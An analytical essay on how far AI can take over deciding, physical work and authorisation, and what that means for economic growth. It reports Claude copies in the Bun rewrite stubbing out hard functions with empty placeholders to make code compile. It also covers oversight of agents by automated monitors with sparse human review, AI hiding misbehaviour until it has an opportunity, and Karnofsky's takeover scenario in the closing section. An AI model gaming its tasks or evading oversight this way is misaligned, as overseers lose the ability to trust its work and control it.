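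The trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger. The participants also decided when to ask for advice. An AI that watched their hands and directed each movement might get better results from the same people. The trial is therefore decent evidence that written instructions from those models did not replace practice, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence could teach.

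An AI that can pay people does not have to rely on novices. About 30 people applied to work at the Stockholm café, some of them with PhDs. Mona, the AI doing the hiring, passed over the applicants with PhDs and chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee.

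## Whether machines could take over the work

Mona found a good barista, but it had to hire one because the café had no machine that could do the whole job. Substitution, in which a machine does a step that a person did before, would remove that need.

People contribute to a plan by deciding on it, doing the work and authorising it. Other people won't go along with a step until someone authorises it by signing for it, owning what it uses and being liable if it goes wrong. In Stockholm, Mona did much of the deciding, the baristas did the work, and Andon Labs authorised both. Machines are taking over deciding much faster than the other two roles.

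### Deciding

The best figures on how much decision-making AI can take over come from AI companies, where nearly all the work happens on computers. Anthropic has begun publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

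According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at this level or at AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5, where an AI would have to find a problem, work out a solution, and build, test and deploy it.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. If the models overstate Claude's share, the true figure is lower than 26%. But a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise, so the direction of the change is more believable than the exact figure.

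"Leads" also overstates what the index measures. A person still chooses the problem by writing the high-level prompt, and Claude then chooses how to solve it.

A project from May 2026 shows how much a single supervisor can delegate. Anthropic bought Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased Claude model to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were making Bun crash. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that it would otherwise have taken three engineers about a year.

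Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the code, and tested the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy would write a translation, two more would look for reasons it was wrong, and another would apply the corrections.

Sumner decided to change programming languages, translate everything at once and keep the program's existing structure. He also watched for problems and responded to them by changing the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Within minutes of the start, copies of Claude were running commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders.

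Sumner could supervise so much work because Bun already had tests that make over a million checks. The new version passed all of them before he accepted it, yet it introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. It also corrected 128 older bugs. Sumner works for Anthropic and has reason to present the project well, and Techzine's *Bun switches from Zig to Rust with Claude’s help* reports strong criticism from Zig programmers. But Anthropic's own coding tool has run on the new version since June, so the result evidently works. Few other decisions can be checked so thoroughly and quickly; a city, for example, can't test a new water tariff overnight and revise it the next morning.

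METR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The staff described signs that this might change soon. Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed from the public version of its review most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

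### Doing

Machines have taken over physical work more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots working in factories in 2024. Most are arms that weld, lift or paint in one place, and engineers have arranged everything around them. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025).

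Humanoid robots could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people, but there are far fewer of them. In May 2025 Davidson and Hadshar estimated that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 in total. That upper limit is the sum of every count they could find, including 53,000 "social-interaction & companion" robots, many of which could not do a day's manual work. Output has grown since then, but a robot that can walk is still far from able to do a plumber's job.

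According to Steel for Fuel's *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains*, plumbers are hard to replace because they work in messy surroundings where exceptions outnumber rules, and because the job requires very fine control of objects. Repairing power lines is similar. The newsletter puts robots for such jobs at least one "giant leap" away, and its author suspects it will take several.

Laboratory robots do better when an experiment repeats one simple procedure. In 2023 researchers at the University of Michigan described BacterAI, a system for finding out which amino acids certain mouth bacteria need to grow. It chose experiments and had robots perform up to 10,000 of them a day, each a small variation on the last. A technician's work is much less uniform, and can include noticing that a culture smells wrong and looking for a broken incubator.

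### Authorising

The law in most countries does not treat an AI as a person. An AI cannot own a building, be a party to a contract or be sued, so a person or a company has to take its place. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a bereaved passenger wrong advice about a refund, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

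Most of the good reasons for such rules have little to do with who does the job better. An injured person needs someone who can pay compensation. The threat of a fine, a prison sentence or the loss of a licence makes people careful, and it is unclear what would have the same effect on an AI. Courts and relatives also want somebody to explain what happened.

Liability can therefore keep a person in a job that a machine does better. Suppose a machine misreads two scans in every thousand and a doctor misreads four, and each mistake leads to $100,000 in compensation. The hospital has to pay for all of the machine's mistakes, but the doctor's insurer covers half the cost of hers. Either way, the hospital pays $200,000 per thousand scans. Compensation costs therefore give it no reason to switch to the machine, although switching would halve the number of patients harmed.

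Legislators can change these rules, and some have started. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews certain routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, a step the law had reserved for clinicians. A human owner remains responsible for the system.

More often, a person keeps the job but does less of it. Sumner read a good deal of the new code himself, but no one could have read all of it closely in 11 days, and he then approved more than a million added lines by pressing one button. At Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time in August. A program screens every action before an agent takes it, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second program reviews what the agents have done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people see about 50 of those.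 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human reviewers have also become the slowest step in producing code at the company. This creates strong pressure to have them check less.

A person who signs off on thousands of decisions without examining them is still liable for them and can stop the whole system, but is unlikely to notice one bad instruction among the rest.

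As Grace points out, employers may prefer workers whose motives they can judge. This is a further reason to keep people, even less able ones, regardless of the law. Suppose an AI does $150 worth of bookkeeping a day and a human does $100 worth, for the same pay. If the owner thinks there is a one in a thousand chance each day that the AI will lose or steal $100,000, the expected loss is $100 a day. The AI is then worth only $50 a day, and the owner does better with a reliable human. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $10 a day and the AI is the better choice.

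Grace's argument is strongest for work in which a single failure would do serious damage, such as running a bank's payments, and weak for work that is easy to redo. It will also weaken if AI systems build up a good record, whether or not they are trustworthy. The owner can only estimate the risk from past behavior, and an AI waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would look just as reliable as an honest one. An owner who insists on a human bookkeeper may also lose business to a competitor who takes the risk of using an AI.

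### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, describes how machines might take over physical work as well. They expect this to begin after AI has automated most thinking. Records of office work are plentiful, while data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

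In their account, AI first makes human workers more productive. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI would advise each of them from moment to moment. It would also improve how whole factories run and coordinate people across large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three numbers:

- 2, because AI could bring the average worker up to the level of the best;
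- 3, because it could bring the average firm up to the level of the best-run firms;
- 2, because people whose office jobs had gone would move into manual work.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. So physical output could rise tenfold before robots replaced anyone.

This seems too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they have better workers and better equipment, so the first two numbers overlap, and advice alone can't supply the equipment. Months of help from consultants raised productivity in the Indian textile plants by only 17%. An AI might do several times better than the consultants and still fall far short of tripling output. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials. And people would have to follow the advice. The cutters in Sialkot had good reason not to when it threatened their pay.

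Human workers' efficiency has a limit, so further growth would require robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect people to keep the tasks they are relatively best at until robots can do everything better. At that point a network of factories could make all the parts for more factories and robots, without any single robot having to copy itself. The speed of this growth is measured by its doubling time, the time it takes for the number of robots and other machines to double.

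They estimate the doubling time in two ways. One compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the buildings and machines they use:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

American manufacturing adds value each year equal to a little under half the value of its physical capital. If all of that went into more physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut the time to a year or less. (Their summary table has the ratio of added value to physical capital upside down, but their calculation uses it correctly.)

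Their other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as many hours, and they assume it would be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. But a rapidly growing robot industry would need new factories, which normally take a year or two to build and which their owners expect to use for many years. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year, assuming that AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making a robot today.

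The note's main text puts the doubling time at about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years", which gives some idea of how uncertain the figure is. Damon Binder later made a fuller estimate that includes the mines and power stations that supply the factories. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. According to the podcast page of Forethought, which published the note, he also found that the economy could double roughly every year if labour were free. His estimate is not quite independent support, because he was one of two people who suggested the factory method used in the note.

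Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster and faster, because in many industries costs fall by a predictable amount each time total production doubles. They guess that after one to five doublings, robots would cost half as much to make, so their growth rate would double. In the last stage, machines would build things at a very small scale. Davidson and Hadshar suggest how fast such machines might multiply by noting that rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

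These last estimates are hard to take seriously as forecasts. When Davidson and Hadshar extend their cost trends until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the middle version gives a doubling time of a few hours, and the fastest gives less than a second. No factory could be built in less than a second, so the trend must break down at some unknown point along the way.

The earlier stages rest on assumptions that are easier to examine. AI must be able to control a robot as well as people control their bodies, which it cannot yet do. Raw materials must not run short, and Davidson and Hadshar argue that past economies have always found substitutes. Every kind of machine in the network must also become easier to make, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that growth could slow if one essential kind did not. The machines that print the most advanced computer chips could plausibly be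 that kind, because only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes them.

### The people who keep the machines running

The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that computers depend on physical work that few if any robots are agile enough to do, such as repairing overhead power lines and underground cables, driving delivery trucks and replacing broken servers. If people stopped doing these jobs, the data centres would fail, and any AI running in them would stop.

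Parts of his list are out of date. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, although delivery drivers also have to carry parcels up stairs. Microsoft Research is developing robots that handle cables and clean optical fibres in data centres without a person guiding them. It also says that data centres still need many technicians, and that repairs can take hours or days. Machines are no closer to taking over the work on power lines.

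Lee thinks money would not quickly solve this. In the discussion below the essay, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and as much thinking capacity as a million workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. It would also have to recruit thousands of skilled people. A remote island would have fewer officials, but the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years.

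Lee disagrees with Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* less than it seems. Lee describes what robots can do now and what it takes to build a factory in a country with planning laws. Davidson and Hadshar describe what could happen once robots are much better and people have chosen to let factories multiply. They say people may choose otherwise, but they expect people to allow it because cheap physical labour would reduce hunger and disease, and because rival states would want the weapons it could make. So the main disagreement is over whether officials and voters who could refuse the permits would do so while a rival country was granting them.

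Lee says people should keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure. One of his readers proposed that repair robots should take orders only from an operator on site, who could run up to ten of them, so that machines would do the work but a person would still have to authorise it. Another replied that a ban on very dexterous robots would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can see whether a robot has hands as capable as a person's but can't easily detect a hidden wireless connection. That reader admitted the ban would be extremely expensive, and it would also have to apply everywhere.

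### Building the replacements

People would have to build the first machines that could replace them. They would have to pour the foundations of the first robot factory, connect it to the grid and fix broken robots until other robots could. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would multiply faster at first than their calculations imply, because human workers and existing factories would help.

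How long this takes depends on how many robots there are at the start. If there are a thousandth as many as the economy would need to run without human labour, ten doublings would be enough, because they would multiply the number of robots by 1,024.

| Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 6 years, as for the world's robots recently | 60 years |
| 2 years, as for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | 20 years |
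| 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 year at first, halving after every third doubling | about 5½ years |

Davidson and Hadshar base the two-year figure on past products that were in great demand. People built all of those products, using materials and workers drawn from a much larger economy. Drawing on the rest of the economy would become harder as robot factories grew to be a large part of it.

Starting from a thousandth may also be too generous. A hundred thousand robots would be a thousandth of a hundred million, but billions of people have jobs, and today's humanoids can't do most of their work. The count should begin only when somebody has a robot that can do the work, and nobody knows when that will be.

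Doubling also makes the change feel sudden. At one doubling a year, robots do about 3% of the work after five years, an eighth after seven, and half after nine. A year later, people aren't needed for any of it. A government that waited for clear signs that robots were displacing workers might have two or three years to respond, after which its citizens would have much less to bargain with.

An AI with a narrow aim might need far fewer machines. To keep a single data centre running, it would need power, a stock of spare parts, and robots that could install them. A few hundred robots might be enough, and they could exist long before robots could run an economy. But when the spare chips ran out, the AI would have to order more from factories that still depended on people.

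## What follows for the pace of change

How fast AI changes the world depends partly on how much of the work people still do. A formula from computing shows how large this effect is.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share between them. The formula that carries his name applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not. If f is the share of the time spent thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, then

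speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, with seven spent thinking (f = 0.7) and three spent building, waiting and getting permission. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in under three days. The other three years would remain, so the project would go about 3.3 times faster. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save less than three days. Halving the other three years, by getting permits and crews sooner, would save eighteen months and raise the speed-up to about 6.6 times.

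The result depends heavily on f. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the speed-ups are:

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 10% (the water system) | 1.1 |
| 70% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when AI takes over the last steps done by people. Automating the first 70% of the work would bring a moderate acceleration, and someone who extrapolated from that could easily underestimate how much faster the work would later become.

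The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that better thinking doesn't change the other steps. But a better thinker may find a way to skip an experiment. The formula also describes a single project, while the pace of change depends on both how many projects people finish and how long each one takes.

Cowen imagines AI producing good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, and argues that the rate of approval would then be the constraint until the FDA, the American drug regulator, improves. He is right if the regulator and hospitals can handle only a limited number of drugs a year. But roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose better candidates and three in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, although no single medicine would arrive sooner.

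### The economists' version

Economists usually ask how much gets produced, not how long it takes. Let A be the amount of work that AI does and H the amount that people do, and let output be

Y = (0.5/A + 0.5/H)^(−1)

Kording and Marinescu's model combines AI work (A) and people's work (H) to produce output. With equal weights and ρ set to −1, the two kinds of work are complements, and output is 1 when A and H are both 1. If H stays at 1, output is 1.33 when A is 2, 1.82 when A is 10, and 1.998 when A is 1,000, and it never exceeds 2 however large A gets.

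If the weights are 0.7 for AI and 0.3 for people instead of one half each, the ceiling rises from 2 to 3.3. The formula is Amdahl's law again, with output in place of speed, and the ceiling depends on how much of the economy's work AI can do. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, puts spending on software at about 2% of the American economy and examines the case where software becomes free and unlimited. In the formula, weights of 0.02 and 0.98 give a ceiling of 1.02, so the country would be about 2% richer.

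The ceiling disappears if machines can also do the people's part. If M is the amount of that work machines do, the second term becomes 0.5/(H + M). With A at 1,000 and H at 1, output is about 2 when M is zero, about 20 when M is 9, and 1,000 when M is 999. Production still needs both kinds of work, but people no longer have to supply either. This is why robot factories matter to growth forecasts.

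Economists call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks, which delays the large gains. The table of speed-ups shows the same pattern.

### Reasons to expect slow change

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave an early version of the slow view in a 2008 essay, *Thinkism*, his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was replying to people who expected a superhuman AI to defeat ageing almost at once. Kelly argued that finding out whether a treatment makes people live longer requires giving it to people and waiting. His objection is mainly about experiments, so it would hold even if everyone did whatever the AI asked.

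The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on people and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect this last process to take decades, and to be slowest where a mistake could kill someone. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

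Tyler Cowen said in a May 2026 speech that 40% to 50% of the American economy, meaning government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, would be "very slow to adjust" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He expects AI to raise growth from about 2% a year to 2.5%.

One of his reasons is what economists call cost disease. When machines make some products very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them and a larger share on things that have not become cheaper, such as nursing. The slow-growing industries then make up more of the economy and pull down its average growth. As AI gets better at writing software, for example, software counts for less of the economy.

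Cowen also relies on the O-ring model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a team's weakest member limits how well the whole team performs. Cowen expects people to become the weakest members of teams that include AI. For example, a user who can't tell how much better this year's AI model is than last year's will probably waste much of the improvement.

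He adds two arguments that are not about the technology itself. American growth has stayed close to 2% a year through enormous changes, for reasons nobody fully understands, and market prices in early 2025 did not suggest that investors expected a rapid transformation. Both are reasonable grounds for doubting a dramatic forecast. But neither is much evidence about a machine able to do nearly all thinking tasks, because no such machine existed during the years of steady growth, and investors can be slow to notice things.

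*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reaches a cautious forecast by fitting a model of weak links to American history. It finds that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), the paper suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

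Those figures depend heavily on how fast automation goes. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier than their paper allows. Jones and Tonetti label their draft preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

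| Growth per year | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| 2%, the usual American rate | 35 years |
| 2.5%, Cowen's forecast | 28 years |
| 13%, the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti | 5.7 years |
| 30%, the blogger's minimum for 2040 | 2.6 years |

### Reasons to expect fast change

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He points out that a small number of discoveries have driven much of the progress in the field, and that many of them could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. The delay came from a missing idea rather than slow cell growth, and a better thinker might have had that idea in the 1990s.

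In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the forecast to technology as a whole, arguing that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The amount of thinking AI systems do is growing hundreds of times faster than the amount people do. Once AI does as much research as all human scientists together, they argue, total research will grow at the AI's rate. At ten times the historical pace, the first atomic test would have come about eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission, instead of six and a half years.

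By Amdahl's law, AI can make research and development ten times faster only if it can speed up steps that now take at least 90% of the time, assuming the other steps stay the same. If those steps take only 70% of the time, the remaining steps have to shrink to about a third of their present length. Amodei expects some of that shrinking, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, because AI would design better experiments and machines would eventually run them. A forecast of a century's progress in a decade therefore depends on the speed of laboratories, factories and regulators as well as the speed of thinking.

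In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview recorded in 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put several objections to Cowen. Cost disease happens because workers are scarce, so a barber's wages have to rise when programmers' wages do. Patel asked why that would still happen if AI could supply any number of workers. Cowen answered that other things would become scarce instead, and named energy, regulation and people's willingness to accept change. Patel also pointed out that China had grown by 10% a year for decades. Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 a head.

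Cowen's answer about China is good, since a poor country can copy what richer countries already do. But catching up could also happen within rich countries, if AI brought their ordinary firms closer to the best ones, as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy. The name comes from the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so each new worker must take somebody else's job. Cowen seems to make a similar assumption, that the world can use only so much intelligence. Mowshowitz replies that people find new uses for things that become cheap. He grants that energy could be a bottleneck, but says an economy that has outgrown its energy supply must already have grown a lot. He thinks Cowen's own expectations about AI imply more growth than the extra half a point Cowen forecasts, and that the forecast makes sense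 only if AI stops getting much better.

A rough calculation supports Mowshowitz on Cowen's half-point figure. If the half of the economy that Cowen says is slow to adjust never improves, while AI work in the other half becomes unlimited, output doubles under the formula above. A doubling over 30 years would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. At half a point a year, it would take about 140 years. For growth to be as slow as Cowen expects, the other half must also change slowly, or the two halves must depend on each other more tightly than this formula allows.

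### Whether intelligence itself runs out

All of these arguments depend on a more intelligent machine having better ideas. The economist Noah Smith questioned this in 2026, after an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical claim that had been open for 87 years, and daily life still looked much as before. He suggested that people may already be close to the limit of what any mind can do at some kinds of thinking. The greatest living mathematician is no better than the rest of us at choosing where to have lunch, and a machine may not be either, because there isn't enough information to do much better.

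The claim that intelligence has reached its limit is different from the claim that plans stall because people won't carry them out, and the two imply different remedies. If cooperation is the obstacle, willing helpers or robots would remove it, and a city with a perfectly obedient workforce would gain a great deal from a superintelligent planner. But if intelligence has reached its limit, that city would gain very little, because its workers would be carrying out plans little better than the ones people already have.

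Smith still expects large gains from AI, through things that computers do well whatever their intelligence, such as running many copies at once and keeping track of enormous amounts of data. One of his examples is the German firm Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines nobody else can match. No document explains how Zeiss makes them, because the knowledge consists of small tricks spread among many employees. With cameras and sensors throughout a factory, AI might learn such tricks and pass them on. This route to growth also needs people's cooperation, because the employees would have to wear the cameras.

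### What happened to software in 2026

Software is the best field in which to test these claims, because AI does more of the work there than almost anywhere else, and developers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and agents, which can write whole sections.

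The increases shrink at every stage between writing code and publishing a product:

| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but this comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary from MIT's business school, explains that the figure for releases leaves out the most independent agents because they can't publish software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

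Demirer and colleagues then checked whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces they examined, and a growing share of the apps had almost no users. Either the extra apps are poor or users have not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

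These results fit the claim about human bottlenecks better than the claim that the gains from intelligence have run out. Each new generation of tools increased the amount of code, from 40% more commits with autocomplete to 140% more with the first agents. The gains shrank at the stages where people had to review changes, combine them and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, where zero means that neither can replace the other. The formula with two halves has an elasticity of 0.5, at which unlimited AI work would double output. At 0.25, it would raise output by only 26%.

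If half the economy is slow to adjust, a gain of 26% over 30 years adds about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. That is close to Cowen's forecast of half a point, which is therefore more defensible than it looked. But an elasticity measured among developers may be wrong for hospitals or farms. It also reflects how people organised work between 2022 and early 2026, which they can change.

### A company that stopped waiting for its reviewers

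One company did reorganise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed, using AI with no spending limit.

The announcement changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising with practice, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the average developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The researchers attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to AI, because other things at the company were also changing. They consider even that an upper bound for the industry, since few firms are as keen or as generous. In older parts of the company's code, the gain was small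 enough that it could have been due to chance.

Colleagues normally read each change before it is added to the main program. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read, and the company did not wait for them to catch up.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
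| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not suddenly collapse. The researchers warn that this measure would miss many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain over the years. They also counted pull requests, which are a poor measure of how useful the software was.

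This firm increased M in the economists' formula. When human reviewers became the bottleneck, machines took over part of their work within months, whether or not the machines did it as well. Other firms have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents, that code "must not be reviewed by humans". It also describes developers who insist that people must stay accountable at every step.

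A human bottleneck therefore lasts only while someone insists on it. The software firm's managers could drop human code review because no law required it and few outsiders would notice the change. Regulators don't let a drug company skip its human trials.

### Who takes up AI quickly

Individuals have taken up AI much faster than organisations have learned to profit from it. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached about 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026, roughly one person in seven, about four years after its launch. Older technologies took 45 years on average just to arrive in a country. People could try ChatGPT for free, without new equipment or anyone else's agreement.

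Firms are slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share using it rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI in under five years. That would be quick by historical standards, though a firm can count as a user without depending on AI for much.

Profits have changed least. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are managers' own reports, and a firm that is still paying to retrain staff may see the benefit later. Competition may also lead firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, which would help the economy without raising profits.

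Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 against reading too much into the number of AI users, because many people who had tried AI used it for only a small part of their working time. Their warning still applies to the figure of 1.2 billion users. But rapid uptake matters even if most use is trivial, because people who already have AI on their phones can put it to more serious use as soon as it improves, without buying or installing anything.

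### How far past delays are a guide

AI reduces only some of the causes of past delays. It makes advice much cheaper, so far more firms could get the kind of coaching the Indian textile plants received.

AI also reduces the work of planning and paperwork. Patel suggested to Cowen that AI would write the best reports the FDA had ever seen. It could write equally good planning applications or sewer tenders. But someone still has to read them, along with any objections that residents use AI to write. Officials could end up with too much to read, as the software firm's reviewers did when writing sped up more than reading. A planning office could use AI to read as well, if the law allowed it and the public trusted the results.

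Competition may push firms to adopt AI faster than they adopted electric motors. The online-shopping company Shopify now expects every employee to use AI effectively, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who had not adopted it. A rival that uses AI can sometimes start operating within weeks, without building a factory. A city water authority faces little of this pressure because it has no rival, and so does a university whose degrees employers will still want next year. Such institutions make up most of Cowen's slow half of the economy.

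However good a plan is, a court can still stop a road and a union can still call a strike. Cowen told Patel that he expects much more opposition once AI begins to change how the world looks, but he declined to predict who would win. He thinks the opposition would come from ordinary people who see the benefits but have raised their children for a different kind of life. Opposition may also delay AI more than it delayed past inventions, because few of those threatened so many educated and well-organised workers at once.

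Conflicts of interest remain too, and the water mafias would fight a good system whoever had designed it.

More effective drugs would only partly shorten trials that take years. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and it takes many patients to tell a small effect from chance. The number of patients needed does fall with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Recruiting fewer patients saves time, but their bodies don't respond any sooner. A trial of a drug for an infection may show results in weeks. For a drug meant to add ten years to people's lives, Kelly's objection still holds unless researchers find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts who will live longer, and confirming that the sign is reliable would take years.

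Cowen thinks a drug that would have taken 20 years to develop might take 10. He presents this as gradual change, but halving the development time of every new medicine would be a large achievement for a technology he expects to add half a percentage point to growth.

The record of slow adoption is therefore a poor guide to anything that one person or one firm can adopt on a computer, where delays are already down to months, but a much better guide to hospitals, cities and power grids. The sums above suggest that an economy made up of both would change faster than Cowen expects but more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, at least while people still do most of the physical work and give the permissions. If AI raises output by between 26% and 100% over 10 to 30 years, growth would be between just under 3% and about 9% a year. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, and it stops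 applying once machines can do the part that people still do.

The range also concerns benefits, which need nearly every step in a long chain to go well, whereas harm can need far fewer steps. Jones points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can be enough to break the chain.

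## Whether refusal could stop a hostile AI

If an AI can do harm in a few steps, it may need only a few people to help, which weakens the argument that people could stop a hostile AI by refusing to help it. The argument is that hardly anyone would help with a plan to harm everyone, themselves included, so the plan would fail. Sharp thought that even dictators fall when enough people stop cooperating, and an AI would start without a dictator's police or a public used to obeying it.

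But an intelligent opponent would look for a plan that doesn't need people, or that hides its purpose from them, so it isn't enough to show that most plans would fail.

### The case that it would find helpers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in his blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that even AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity. He assumes for the sake of argument that they want to and that they cooperate with one another.

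Much of his case rests on their numbers. He supposes that training such a system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for a total of

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. They could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money and pay for more computers.

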